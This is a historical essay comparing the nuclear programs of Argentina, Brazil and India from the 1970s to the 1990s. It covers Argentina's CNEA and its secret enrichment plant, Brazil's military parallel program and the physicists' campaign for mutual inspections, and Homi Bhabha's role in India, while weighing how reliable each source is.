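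After India's nuclear test in 1974, the exporting countries met in secret and agreed to restrict sales of enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water technology. Canada and the United States then required Argentina either to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty or to open all its nuclear plants to inspection. Castro Madero rejected the treaty because it gave states with nuclear weapons different rights from states without them. In mid-1977 he said publicly that Argentina could make a nuclear explosive and that only a political decision held it back. This was probably a boast, since CNEA had separated less than a gram of plutonium. But it shows that he was willing to use the weapons option in bargaining, even if he had no wish to exercise it.

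The reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires, worried Washington most. CNEA hired the Argentine company Techint in 1977 to build it. The CIA's *Argentina* (1985), a secret assessment since released, put the plant's planned output at 18 to 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for two or three nuclear explosives. CNEA did not intend to accept inspection of the plant itself. But the only used fuel available came from the two power reactors, and that fuel would have remained under safeguards inside the plant. Castro Madero said he wanted the technology ready so that Argentina could decide for itself in the 1990s whether to reprocess. Construction stopped in 1983, and CNEA cancelled the contract in 1991 under American pressure. By then the unfinished plant had cost about 400 million dollars.

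### Repression inside the commission

The dictatorship had also changed who worked on plutonium. In 1976 security forces abducted several members of CNEA's reprocessing group. One of them, the physicist Máximo Victoria, later said that armed men had taken him and eight others from CNEA, where the head of logistics was a navy captain. The captives spent twenty days on a navy ship under interrogation and torture, and then months in prison without charge. While Victoria was in prison, the colonel who had taken charge of reprocessing visited the prisoners and brought them what Victoria called "homework", documents about technical problems.

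According to figures CNEA's human rights commission published in 2006, the regime abducted 25 staff members, 15 of whom are still missing, and dismissed more than 200. One of the missing is Antonio Misetich, a physicist with a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had been a serious candidate to run CNEA.

Many former employees told Hurtado de Mendoza that Castro Madero had protected them. On the morning after the coup, soldiers at headquarters checked names against a list and sent some staff to an assembly hall. Witnesses believed that Castro Madero's intervention got them released. The chemist Tomás Buch, whom the regime had expelled from his university, said that CNEA's sister company INVAP hired him with Castro Madero's consent and that his hiring was hidden from the intelligence service. But Castro Madero's administration kept about 500 secret files on employees.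 Domingo Quilici, who was abducted with Victoria, believed that Castro Madero must have known his appointment came with an ideological purge, and that he could have refused his support but did not. Castro Madero may well have saved some colleagues while accepting the purge that removed others.

These conditions make it hard to tell what the staff thought of the program. The government kidnapped scientists, so the lack of open objections is poor evidence that the staff agreed with the program. Some told Hurtado de Mendoza that they had kept working because they expected the laboratories to outlast the regime. They may have meant it, but they told him this about twenty years after the dictatorship ended.

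### The secret plant at Pilcaniyeu

The scientists themselves proposed the enrichment project. Their group, led by the physicist Conrado Varotto, worked at CNEA and INVAP, a company that CNEA and the province of Río Negro had set up in 1976. Varotto later said that the decision to go ahead came in 1978, after the US Congress had restricted nuclear exports and the Carter administration had withheld enriched fuel for a research reactor that Argentina was selling to Peru. Castro Madero signed the secret authorisation on 1 August of that year, which supports Varotto's account. But CNEA had wanted a complete fuel cycle since the mid-1960s, so the American refusal probably did more to speed up the project than to inspire it.

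The team chose gaseous diffusion. Pumps force a uranium gas, uranium hexafluoride, through porous membranes, and the molecules containing uranium-235 pass through slightly more easily because they are lighter. Each stage can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most about 1.0043, so a plant needs a long series of stages, called a cascade. Centrifuges need far less electricity, but the team judged that Argentina could not yet design them. It thought that diffusion would need 4,000 compressors and that local workshops could make them.

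The founding document limited enrichment to 20 percent, well below the usual level for weapons. Only selected staff would know the whole project, and junior employees were not to know its purpose. The first 20 or so specialists, all civilians, worked in a former microbiology laboratory outside Bariloche. They obtained their first milligrams of enriched uranium in February 1981, and a chemist measured them secretly at night in CNEA's own laboratory. The main plant was built at Pilcaniyeu, 60 kilometres from Bariloche. By late 1982 the project employed the equivalent of 236 full-time workers.

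Varotto claimed all the technology was Argentine, though he noted that the machines for making membranes were entirely American and that some had arrived during the Falklands War of 1982. The CIA reported that INVAP had used dummy companies to buy equipment in Western Europe. Castro Madero later put the total cost at $62.5 million, all from CNEA's ordinary budgets, and the foreign share of purchases at 15.5 percent.

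In July 1983 a cascade of 400 stages produced uranium more enriched than the team had expected. In October, days before Raúl Alfonsín won the presidential election, the plant yielded several kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride. Castro Madero told Alfonsín about the enrichment two weeks before the public announcement on 18 November. Alfonsín worried about sanctions, but Castro Madero argued that Argentina would avoid them by revealing the plant voluntarily.

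By then, CNEA was still far from having a supply of bomb material. Even in theory, passing natural uranium once through 400 stages enriches it to only about 4 percent. The announced plant was much larger and would make 500 kilograms of 20 percent enriched uranium a year. The CIA thought that the buildings and equipment could support this, but that technical problems would probably delay significant production until the late 1980s. As designed, with 1,840 stages, the plant could not enrich natural uranium to weapons grade in a single pass. CNEA could have reached weapons grade by adding about 700 stages or by feeding partly enriched uranium through the plant again, and no inspectors would have been there to see it.

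### Did anyone in power want a bomb?

The plants arouse suspicion mainly because of what they could do and how little Argentina seemed to need them. Its power reactors ran on natural uranium. Enriched uranium was useful for research reactors and exports, and Varotto's team also planned to enrich the power reactors' fuel slightly, but none of this was urgent enough to explain the secrecy. The country also had adequate oil and large rivers not yet developed for hydropower. The 1978 document even described the benefits as strictly a matter of national security and Argentina's independence in its international decisions.

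The meaning of that phrase is disputed. Jacques Hymans, who emphasises the psychology of leaders, connected it to fuel for nuclear submarines. Eduardo Santos, the physicist who drafted the document, told Hurtado de Mendoza that it meant jobs, energy and freedom from expensive imports. The navy did want a submarine reactor, and INVAP and CNEA began design studies after British nuclear submarines took part in the Falklands War. But those studies started four years after the enrichment project, so they are weak evidence of its original purpose.

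By 1985 the CIA had found no evidence that CNEA had started a weapons program or that Argentina intended to develop weapons, and it had not observed the explosives tests that designing a bomb would require. It thought that prestige had mattered more to the nuclear program than energy or weapons, but that important groups in the country supported the program partly because it kept a weapons option open. The agency's failure to find a weapons program deserves only moderate weight, because the 1983 announcement took American intelligence by surprise even though the CIA, by its own account, had known of a secret nuclear site at Pilcaniyeu since 1981.

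Historians have since used documents and interviews that the CIA did not have. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, divides earlier scholars into two schools. The first believed that Argentina and Brazil each developed nuclear technology as insurance against the other. The second held that the Argentine program aimed at civilian technology, since there was no evidence that anyone with real power had ever considered a weapons program. Spektor places Redick in the second school based on a 1995 study, which came twenty years after Redick's warning about the resemblance to India.

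Spektor's research supports the second school on a narrower point. He finds that neither government seriously feared that the other would build a bomb. He also reports that in the early 1980s Argentine officials proposed that the two countries jointly renounce peaceful nuclear explosions, and that Brazil refused. A government secretly preparing such an explosion would have had little reason to propose this. Still, the absence of fear removes only one motive for a bomb and leaves others, such as prestige or the ambitions of particular officers.

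### Rapacioli and the army plan

General Leopoldo Galtieri, who led the junta during the Falklands War, may have been one such officer. According to Notife's *El plan de Galtieri para hacer la bomba atómica*, which reprints a 2006 investigation by the newspaper *Clarín*, the army had a secret nuclear plan under his orders. Between 1980 and 1982 Lieutenant Colonel Ricardo Rapacioli, who had a doctorate in physics, designed a laboratory for making plutonium metal, to be attached to the reprocessing plant at Ezeiza. He also studied a neutron reflector, a layer around the core of a bomb that increases its yield.

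The best evidence is Rapacioli's confidential résumé from 1989, which the army released to *Clarín* under a decree on access to public information. It lists work on nuclear explosions and the design of the laboratory. He was applying for promotion to general and may have exaggerated, but inventing such a claim would have been risky because his superiors could check it. The résumé is therefore fairly good evidence that he did some design work.

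The evidence that Galtieri ordered it is much weaker. It comes from an unnamed civilian physicist, who recalled Rapacioli saying in April 1982 that Galtieri had asked him years earlier for preliminary calculations for a bomb. An unnamed soldier who helped with the calculations called them absolutely rudimentary. General Mario Benjamín Menéndez, whose command included Rapacioli's team, denied authorising the laboratory. Colonel Luis Argüello, who ran the Ezeiza project, said Rapacioli visited only for coffee and that he himself never received an order to build a bomb. Rapacioli had died in 2000. Pozzo treats the plan as an attempt to build a nuclear explosive, but he relies heavily on the same newspaper report and so provides little independent confirmation.

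*Clarín*'s technical claims also have problems. It wrote that a bomb like the one used on Hiroshima needs 12 kilograms of plutonium, but the Hiroshima bomb contained uranium. It also claimed that the laboratory and the reflector could serve only to make a bomb. But the CIA noted that in early 1984 CNEA itself disclosed plans for a laboratory that would make 13 kilograms of plutonium metal a year, along with a larger amount of plutonium oxide. It is unclear whether this was Rapacioli's design under another name. Either CNEA had adopted part of the army's plan, or it had its own reasons to want plutonium metal, in which case wanting the metal is weaker proof of a bomb project than *Clarín* supposed.

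*Clarín* reported that the plan ended before the Falklands War, partly because CNEA resisted it. Admiral Ernesto Fitte remembered Castro Madero refusing even to discuss a bomb during the war, because the British would answer one Argentine bomb with ten. An unnamed admiral described a heated argument in which Emilio Massera, a powerful navy leader, told Castro Madero that he would end up as CNEA's doorman. Both stories date from long after the events, but they agree with everything Castro Madero said in public about peaceful purposes.

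If the army plan was real, the second school is wrong to claim that nobody with power considered a bomb, and CNEA was in a position to obstruct one, because the army needed its fuel, plant and engineers. It is less certain how much Castro Madero's opposition mattered. The reprocessing plant was years behind schedule, and in 1985 the CIA thought it could not start before late 1988. Even with Castro Madero's full support, Rapacioli would have had no Argentine plutonium before the junta fell. Nor had Castro Madero kept soldiers away from plutonium, since an army colonel ran the Ezeiza project throughout his presidency.

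### Civilian control and the verdict on CNEA

Alfonsín took office on 10 December 1983. Castro Madero resigned that month, and the engineer Alberto Costantini became CNEA's first civilian president. The new government dismissed the officers who had run the Ezeiza plant. It also cut CNEA's budget sharply, though Hurtado de Mendoza attributes this to inflation and foreign debt. Alfonsín's foreign minister, Dante Caputo, had regarded the nuclear program as a sinister creation of the dictatorship, but the government soon adopted much of the military's position. It continued to refuse inspection of all nuclear plants and kept the enrichment project. In July 1987 Alfonsín showed Pilcaniyeu to the president of Brazil, a step towards the mutual inspections the two countries later agreed to.

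This continuity suggests that CNEA, more than the junta, wanted a full fuel cycle. Alfonsín had announced a review of the entire nuclear program before he took office, and his government was taking legal action against the former military rulers, so it would have had good reason to expose a bomb project. Neither Hurtado de Mendoza nor Spektor reports that it found one. Their silence doesn't prove there was no such project, but it is stronger evidence than the denials of the people who had run the program.

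On this evidence, CNEA pushed for nuclear capability but not for a bomb. It was still an Advocate, because its scientists proposed and built an uninspected enrichment plant, which shortened the path to a weapon. Castro Madero was probably also a Brake on officers who wanted more, but mainly through his personal opposition. If Massera or Galtieri had replaced him with someone more willing, his successor would have inherited the same plants and staff, and the main remaining obstacles would have been shortages of money and plutonium.

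## Brazil: the armed forces' secret program and the physicists who opposed it

Brazil's military government, in power from 1964 to 1985, ended up with two nuclear programs, while Argentina had a single commission. The public program bought reactors and fuel technology from West Germany under international inspection. From 1979, the armed forces and the National Nuclear Energy Commission (CNEN) ran a secret program outside safeguards that Brazilians later called the parallel program. Some Brazilian physicists worked in the secret program and others campaigned against its military side, although many in both groups wanted the country to master nuclear technology on its own.

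### Why the German agreement disappointed officers and physicists

Brazil's first power station, Angra I, had already given the country reasons to distrust foreign suppliers. The American company Westinghouse built the plant without passing on any technology, and some Brazilian scientists called it a black box, as Chaves recounts in *O Programa Nuclear e a Construção da Democracia* (2014). The fuel supply then became uncertain in 1974, when the US Atomic Energy Commission had more orders for enriched uranium than its plants could fill. The commission stopped signing new contracts and made its commitments to 45 foreign reactors, including two contracts in Brazil, conditional, according to Kassenova's *An Evolving Identity* (2014). Brazil imported about 90 percent of its oil at the time, and the price had just risen about fourfold.

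President Ernesto Geisel's government therefore looked for a country that would sell it technology for the whole nuclear fuel cycle. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply at least eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. In *Origins and Evolution of the Brazilian Nuclear Program (1947-2011)*, Patti calls this the largest technology transfer ever agreed between an industrialised and an industrialising country. He judges that Brazil wanted the technology only for civilian purposes at that time.

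The agreement gave Brazil the jet nozzle method of enriching uranium instead of centrifuges. West Germany shared its centrifuge technology with partners in the European fuel company Urenco, and one of them, the Netherlands, vetoed the transfer at the request of the United States. In the jet nozzle method, a mixture of uranium gas and a lighter gas flows at high speed around a tight curve, where the heavier molecules drift to the outside and a blade splits the stream. Nobody had made it work on an industrial scale. Carlos Feu Alvim, who later became a secretary of the Brazilian-Argentine inspection agency, told Kassenova that it would have been uneconomical at best and that Brazil's scientists opposed it.

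Brazil also did not receive the means to turn uranium ore concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in both jet-nozzle and centrifuge enrichment. Patti writes that West Germany refused to transfer the process. Chaves, citing Patti's earlier research, says that the agreement promised it but that West Germany did not have it. Either way, Brazil had bought an enrichment plant that it could not feed with its own uranium. France and Britain would not sell Brazil the process unless it put all its nuclear plants under safeguards.

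Physicists had objected to the agreement from the start. Marcelo Damy, who had built Brazil's largest research reactor, criticised the choice of enriched uranium over natural uranium or thorium, which Brazilian physicists had traditionally favoured. In *Technology, politics, and development*, Cameron (2018) finds that the early critics mainly wanted nuclear autonomy for Brazil and had little immediate effect. They had more influence once Congress opened an inquiry in 1978. Witnesses and expert reports described how little technology Brazil was getting and how poor the jet nozzle was, and Chaves thinks this weakened support for the agreement in Congress. By 1978, American officials expected the agreement to fail on its own because of its technical problems and its Brazilian critics.

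However, officers who wanted a national program without inspectors could use the same criticisms. Chaves counts the inquiry among the reasons the parallel program began when it did. The missing gas technology and American pressure probably mattered more, since the government knew about both independently of Congress. But insofar as the physicists discredited the inspected program, they made an uninspected one more attractive, which presumably few of them wanted.

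### How the services divided the work

In 1978 the National Security Council, which advised the president, identified the missing gas technology as the main weakness of the German agreement. In March 1979 President Geisel approved a group to study what a civilian institute in São Paulo could do about it. By June, under his successor João Figueiredo, the council had approved an independent project at the institute, which became known as the Institute for Energy and Nuclear Research (IPEN). IPEN had no part in the German agreement, so the agreement's safeguards did not cover the project.

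The project soon grew. On 21 February 1985, about three weeks before the military left power, the council's secretariat sent the president a top-secret description of the whole program. The tasks below come from that document, as Chaves and Patti report it, and the results come mostly from Kassenova.

| Body | Project | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | Ciclone | Enrich uranium with centrifuges and build a demonstration plant | First centrifuges in 1981, pilot plant in 1988 |
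| Navy | Remo | Develop a reactor for submarines | Still under development in 2014 |
| Air force | Solimões | Enrich uranium with lasers and develop "peaceful" nuclear explosives | The project petered out |
| Army | Atlântico | Make very pure graphite and build a small reactor able to produce plutonium | The project petered out |
| CNEN | No separate name | Supply uranium compounds and alloys, and develop reprocessing | Gas conversion worked at IPEN by the early 1980s |

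A centrifuge spins uranium gas fast enough to push the heavier molecules towards the wall. Laser enrichment uses light tuned to act on uranium-235 alone. The army's reactor would have run on natural uranium, like the graphite reactor that Sweden's defence researchers had in mind in 1948.

Rex Nazaré Alves, who headed CNEN for most of the program, said that to prevent leaks, the research groups worked separately and did not communicate. Spektor attributes the services' separation to their rivalry over tight budgets and finds no grand plan behind it. Both explanations can be true, but Spektor's accounts better for the duplication, because secrecy alone was no reason for two services to develop enrichment separately. A cautious planner, however, might also have backed two methods in case one failed.

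### What civilian researchers supplied, and why they joined

The navy depended on IPEN, which developed the conversion process that the German agreement had left out. The navy built its first centrifuges there under the engineer Othon Pinheiro da Silva, and nine were running by 1984. Sixty engineers and 120 technicians worked on the navy's share of the program. Freire Junior, Hurtado and colleagues (2015), in *Nuclear Weapons in Regional Contexts*, add that the National Research Council and university laboratories in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro took part. CNEN helped fund and coordinate the work.

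The program also had foreign help. Morrison, in *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*, reports that IPEN hired technicians trained in Germany. She also quotes a researcher who claimed that the government delayed announcing its success so that it could secretly import machinery, including a West German lathe. Freire Junior and colleagues note that the centrifuge blueprint and the fast valves came from undisclosed sources. The program was "autonomous" mainly in the sense that no foreign government could inspect or stop it.

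*The Military Program in Brazil* (Barletta, 1997) offers the best explanation of why civilians joined. Barletta starts from a coalition within Brazil to explain both how the armed forces built this capacity with little money and strong opposition, and why they then stopped short of a bomb. In Chaves's summary, officers wanted to keep up with Argentina and acquire the technology of a world power, while civilian scientists, diplomats and politicians wanted to escape the limits of the German agreement. The two groups never had to agree on what the program was for, because enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a submarine as well as a bomb.

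The navy's program was so secret that only four-star admirals knew every part of it, according to João Roberto Martins Filho, a defence analyst who spoke to Kassenova. A chemist at IPEN could therefore sincerely believe he was working on reactor fuel, and his own work would have given him little reason to doubt it. The physicist Luiz Pinguelli Rosa, one of the program's leading critics, told Chaves that scientists supported nuclear research and autonomy but strongly opposed building a weapon. He said this in 2013, long after building a bomb had become indefensible in Brazil, so he may have remembered his colleagues as more united than they were. Whatever they believed, the researchers at IPEN count as Advocates because they supplied the gas and helped build the centrifuges that shortened Brazil's path to fissile material.

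### Did the navy want a bomb?

Writers outside Brazil have usually described the parallel program as a nuclear weapons program. Spektor finds instead that some officers favoured developing weapons one day but never gained much political support. The navy ran the only part that could enrich uranium, and it won the struggle for money and authority over the program. It was also the one service that actively argued against weapons. It wanted nuclear-powered submarines, which can stay submerged far longer than diesel ones.

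Spektor's evidence includes a three-day group interview with former Brazilian and Argentine officials. They had an obvious reason to deny that they had wanted a bomb, but other evidence supports their account of the navy. Kassenova, citing Spektor's research, reports that the military offered Brazil's leaders a weapons option at least three times and never got approval. Archival documents found by Patti and the historian Rodrigo Mallea indicate that the offers came from groups in the air force, not the navy. These findings aren't fully independent, because the historians share many of the same documents and interviews, but they don't rest only on the navy's own account.

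The reported enrichment levels were also well below weapons grade. In September 1987, when President José Sarney announced that Brazil could enrich uranium, IPEN reportedly had several kilograms enriched to 1.2 percent. The navy's pilot plant at Aramar, near Iperó in São Paulo state, was designed to enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent. Morrison mentions an alleged 1989 announcement that Brazil had enriched small amounts to 20 percent.

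The navy's work still carried a proliferation risk. A submarine program gives a country a good reason to enrich uranium, and some navies use fuel enriched to more than 90 percent. Engineers who could build one cascade could build more. The navy therefore acted as an Advocate by building enrichment plants and as a Brake by advising restraint, much like Castro Madero in Argentina. It also had a selfish reason for restraint. Barletta suggests that the armed forces tacitly gave up the theoretical option of a bomb in exchange for keeping their real role in nuclear technology. The navy had the most to lose, because an openly military explosive could have ended its submarine project, which survived the end of the parallel program.

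However, the program as a whole did aim at a nuclear explosive. The document of February 1985 lists "the production of nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes" among its objectives, alongside naval propulsion. Since a peaceful nuclear explosive is technically the same as a bomb, this is the strongest evidence for the common picture. The document was internal and written for the president, so there was no foreign audience to reassure or impress. But it is a statement of aims and doesn't prove that anyone had orders to build a device. Patti's reading, that Brazil wanted the ability to build a bomb without deciding to build one, fits both the document and the refusals the air force received.

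### Cachimbo and the bomb designs

In 1986 Brazilians learned of shafts at an air force base in the Serra do Cachimbo, in the Amazonian state of Pará. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) puts the depth of the test shaft at 300 metres. Sarney's government denied any intention to build or test a nuclear device and, according to Americas Quarterly (2015), told Argentina that the shafts were for nuclear waste. According to technical assessments, a shaft there could contain a test of a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima.

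The shaft is good evidence that part of the air force was preparing for a nuclear explosion. The 1985 document gives the air force, which owned the base, the job of developing nuclear explosives, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the shaft was for waste. The government dropped its denial in 1990, and that September President Fernando Collor shovelled lime into the shaft in front of the press. General Rubens Bayma Denys, who had been Sarney's chief military aide, later said that Sarney's government had already sealed the shafts and that Collor had them reopened for the press event. Denys had a reason to defend the government he had served, so his claim needs independent support.

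The reported bomb designs are less certain. Morrison writes that, according to one source, a congressional inquiry in 1990 revealed designs for two devices, one yielding 20 to 30 kilotons and the other 12. This is at best a third-hand report. Chaves's short account of the inquiry mentions no designs. He says the inquiry made the program's objectives public, criticised its irregular funding, recommended civilian supervision and took a favourable view of Brazilian enrichment. The air force was responsible for developing an explosive, so it may well have drawn up designs, but the claim needs support from the inquiry's own report.

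In August 2005 Sarney said on television that the military had tried to build a bomb and that he had ended the effort when he took office. A few weeks later José Luiz Santana, a former head of CNEN, confirmed that the program had existed but said the military had continued it until 1990. Each account reflects well on the man who gave it, crediting either Sarney or the government that appointed Santana with stopping the bomb. Santana's testimony has some weight because, as the new head of CNEN, he would have been well placed to see records and question staff. But he had opposed the parallel program before his appointment, and he was recalling events from fifteen years earlier.

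Both say that the work took place, and the 1985 document supports this, but they disagree about when it stopped. Santana's later date is harder to confirm. Patti writes that the government merged the secret program with the inspected one in 1989, although a small group in the air force could have continued after that.

The evidence suggests that the air force made a real but limited effort to build a nuclear device. It had a shaft and possibly designs, but its lasers never produced the uranium it needed. To get that uranium, it would have needed the navy's centrifuges, in much greater numbers, and a president willing to order the two services to work together.

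### What the Brazilian Physics Society did

The Brazilian Physics Society, founded in 1966, and the larger Brazilian Society for the Progress of Science became the main voices of scientists on nuclear policy. Chaves finds that their members often disagreed about the program, so they campaigned less for particular policies than for more democratic policymaking. Their reports, including one on faults at Angra I, gave other opponents technical arguments. As late as 2011, a commission of the physics society complained that CNEN both funded nuclear research and supervised its safety, as Lopes reported in *Físicos criticam falta de independência de programa nuclear* (2011).

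The society took its most direct action against a bomb in December 1983, when Brazil was still under military rule and the month Raúl Alfonsín took office in Argentina. The society's president, Fernando de Souza Barros, and the president of the Argentine Physics Association, Luis Másperi, signed a declaration asking their governments to cooperate on nuclear matters and accept mutual control. In January 1984 the Argentine association also asked Alfonsín to end military interference in nuclear affairs.

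In July 1984 the Mexican physics society joined the Brazilian and Argentine societies in a statement for nuclear disarmament and mutual inspections throughout Latin America and the Caribbean. The three signed it in São Paulo, at a meeting of the region's physics societies. From then on, the Brazilian and Argentine societies issued a joint declaration every year in favour of mutual control. Physicists from the two countries had worked together since the 1940s, which probably made it easier to agree on a text.

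The news about Cachimbo in 1986 gave the physicists their best argument, because the government was now denying the purpose of a site that no outsider could inspect. Freire Junior and colleagues describe no separate statement on Cachimbo by the physics society, but the physicists continued to call for inspections in their annual declarations. Inspections would have been a practical way to check the government's denial, but they did not follow quickly. The government kept the parallel program secret for another year and left the armed forces in charge of it.

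It is also hard to show that physicists were responsible for the clause in the 1988 constitution that limits nuclear activity to peaceful purposes. Chaves calls the clause a victory for the military lobby, because it left officers free to argue that a peaceful nuclear explosion was legal. If he is right, scientists who wanted to rule out a Brazilian bomb got much less than the wording suggests. Collor closed this gap in 1990, when he told the United Nations that Brazil was also giving up peaceful nuclear explosions.

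Barletta's argument about norms gives the clause more importance. He thinks Brazilian governments unintentionally constrained their successors. They had supported disarmament and a Latin America free of nuclear weapons abroad, partly to defend their own uninspected program, and many Brazilians came to take these principles seriously. By the 1980s a president would have found it hard to defend a bomb in public. The physicists' declarations fit this account well, since they asked the government to prove what it had long claimed. But no president ever had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, so nobody knows how well the norm would have restrained one who did.

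### From presidential visits to joint inspections

On 30 November 1985 Alfonsín and Sarney met at Foz do Iguaçu, on the border between their countries, and issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy that set up a working group of diplomats, scientists and technicians. A draft from the previous month, published by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, had gone further and proposed "a system of mutual guarantees" that all nuclear materials and plants would serve peaceful purposes.

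Sarney and Alfonsín visited each other's nuclear plants before the two countries began inspections. In July 1987 Sarney visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. Before he announced Brazil's success in enriching uranium that September, he told Alfonsín in a personal letter. Alfonsín visited the navy's plant at Iperó in April 1988, and Sarney saw the unfinished reprocessing plant at Ezeiza in November. These visits weakened one of the Brazilian military's main arguments for secrecy, the supposed strategic contest with Argentina. Spektor reports that the Argentines already knew about Cachimbo and chose not to let it stop the talks. They were not especially afraid of Brazil, and they understood that its government had more difficulty controlling the armed forces' nuclear work.

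The visits could not replace measuring and counting nuclear material. In 1991 the two countries agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Under its system, inspectors from each country check the other's plants. That December, both countries and ABACC signed an agreement with the IAEA that added international safeguards. The resulting system was close to what the physicists had requested eight years earlier.

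### How much the physicists prepared the agreement

Freire Junior and colleagues conclude that scientists in both countries were influential in building this trust. One of the four authors, Souza Barros, signed the declaration whose effect they are judging, and the article they cite for that effect is by Másperi, who also signed it. Their account may still be right, and the declarations are well documented. But Freire Junior and colleagues show only what the physicists asked for and that the governments later did something similar. They don't cite a minister or president who changed his mind because of the declaration.

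Other scholars give scientists an important role. Paulo Wrobel and John Redick wrote a 1998 article about that role, and Chaves cites them when he says that the scientific communities strongly influenced the opening of the secret program. Freire Junior and colleagues rely on them for the more modest claim that the declarations had some effect on the public and reinforced a direction the governments were already taking. Sara Kutchesfahani's *Politics and the Bomb* (2013) covers the part experts play in creating agreements of this kind.

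Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "scientists". Spektor also thinks scientists helped, but he mostly means the staff of the two atomic energy commissions. They had trained together in Europe and the United States, met at conferences and exchanged technical information under agreements between their governments. He reports that scientists in neither country seriously believed the other was heading for a bomb. The commissions' staff could reassure their own governments in private, although Spektor admits that some of the evidence for these contacts is anecdotal. The physics societies pressed the governments in public and had no control over the plants. It would be a mistake to credit the societies with the effect of the commissions' contacts, especially as CNEN was helping to run the secret program at the time.

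The order of events also counts against giving the physicists too much credit. The two military governments settled their dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, more than three years before the joint declaration. According to Americas Quarterly, an American congressman, Paul Findley, was the first to propose mutual inspections. The Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response* describes how Brazil's foreign minister, Saraiva Guerreiro, suggested in 1983 that the two governments jointly state that they did not intend to make nuclear explosives. This seems to contradict Spektor's finding that Brazil refused such a statement. According to a diplomatic report summarised by the Wilson Center, Alfonsín and his foreign minister wanted the statement but some in the Brazilian government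 remained opposed, which probably explains the discrepancy.

Officers, diplomats and presidents had their own reasons to cooperate. Officers in both countries hoped that a common front would protect their programs from American pressure. Diplomats saw most clearly the disadvantages of staying outside the international rules, and they found language that both sides could accept. Presidents Alfonsín and Sarney wanted to strengthen civilian rule. Both countries were also short of money. Freire Junior and colleagues themselves note that American trade restrictions led Brazilian companies to favour international inspections.

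Pereira (2017) finds that military figures led the dialogue from 1979 to 1982, and that civilians gained influence from 1983 and predominated after 1988. The physicists could therefore have had more influence from 1983 than before. But *Un arduo camino a la cooperación* (2025) attributes the cooperation to political regimes, the ideology of the ruling elites, regional rivalry, material resources and the United States, and does not list scientists as a factor.

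The physicists probably made mutual inspections with Argentina easier to defend in public, especially once Brazil had a civilian president who needed support against the armed forces, so the physics society was a fairly weak Brake. Without its declarations, inspections might have come later or covered less, but the two governments would still have had most of their reasons to cooperate, and the navy would still have preferred submarines.

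Some opponents of the parallel program gained direct power over it in 1990. Collor replaced the head of CNEN, Nazaré Alves, whom the press called "the father of the bomb", with Santana, already a member of the commission. He also brought into his government José Goldemberg, a physicist who had chaired the physics society's founding assembly and become one of the program's best-known critics. The Wilson Center credits Santana with a very important role in dismantling the secret structure, which years of declarations had failed to do. He had the authority to act because Collor had chosen an opponent of the program to run the commission. The navy's centrifuges were already working by then, and they survived the change. In 2004 Brazil began building an industrial enrichment plant that uses them, this time under inspection.

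## India: one atomic agency under leaders who disagreed about the bomb

Three men led India's Atomic Energy Commission in the decade before the country's first nuclear explosion in May 1974. Homi Bhabha, a physicist trained at Cambridge, wanted India to be able to build a bomb and argued for it in public. Vikram Sarabhai, who succeeded him in 1966, thought a bomb was a poor use of money. Homi Sethna was in charge during the test. The main laboratory at Trombay, near Bombay, kept many of the same senior staff throughout, so India's case helps show what effect a change of leader had.

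### Bhabha's access to the prime minister

When the government created the Department of Atomic Energy in August 1954, it made Bhabha its secretary, or top civil servant. He answered directly to the prime minister, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive (2001), a website on the history of nuclear arms. By 1958 the department was spending a third of India's research budget. That year the government gave the Atomic Energy Commission, which Bhabha chaired, "full executive and financial powers", according to official records quoted in *Unfriendly guardians* (Ji, 2021).

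George Perkovich, an American historian of the Indian program, describes this as a bargain in the interview *A Bomb Is Born*. Bhabha, who had offers from Princeton and elsewhere, agreed to stay in India if the government paid for a grand nuclear establishment. Jawaharlal Nehru, prime minister until his death in May 1964, knew it could one day produce a bomb. Scientists who disagreed with Nehru had no such access. Mukherjee points out in an essay on Bhabha's influence that the nuclear physicist Meghnad Saha, for example, opposed Nehru's atomic policy and never gained power comparable to Bhabha's.

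The Atomic Energy Act of 1962 allowed the government to restrict information about nuclear work, and ministers were guarded even with parliament. In a debate recorded by the Parliament of India (1970), a member complained that the government would not tell him how much plutonium or heavy water the country produced. Foreign newspapers had already printed the heavy-water figures, and the reactor's foreign suppliers could work out the plutonium output themselves. The secrecy therefore did more to stop Indian critics from checking the agency's claims than to keep information from foreign governments.

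Bhabha was careful about what he put in writing. In April 1964 he wrote a confidential letter to Lal Bahadur Shastri, who handled atomic energy matters in Nehru's last months and then succeeded him. He denied a press report that his agency was seeking a decision to build the bomb, and pointed out that no paper proposing one had gone to Shastri or Nehru (Bhabha (1964), *Note, Homi Bhabha to Shri Lal Bahadur Shastri*). P. K. Iyengar, a Trombay physicist who worked on the 1974 device, later wrote that Bhabha's vision had included the atom bomb (Iyengar (2009), *Briefings on Nuclear Technology*). Both statements can be true, since Bhabha could have wanted a bomb without formally asking for one.

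### The cost estimate of October 1964

Bhabha became bolder after Nehru died. On 4 October 1964 he declared that India could make a bomb within 18 months, as Abraham and Ramana recount. China tested its first bomb on 16 October, and eight days later Bhabha gave a talk on All India Radio for United Nations Day. The subject was disarmament, but he told listeners that nuclear weapons were cheap and could deter a much stronger state.

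Bhabha took his prices from the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had published projected charges for peaceful nuclear explosives. A 10-kiloton explosive would cost $350,000 and a 2-megaton explosive $600,000. He put the cost of fifty atomic bombs at less than 100 million rupees (about $21 million) and of fifty hydrogen bombs at about 150 million rupees (about $31 million). These totals are close to fifty times the American price of one device.

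The American charges were the price of one more explosive from an existing American industry, whereas India had yet to separate enough plutonium for a single bomb. Bhabha's totals left out the cost of building such an industry, and of the aircraft, missiles, command systems and early warning that an arsenal requires. Including hydrogen bombs was especially unrealistic, because India had not yet built the simpler fission bomb needed to set one off.

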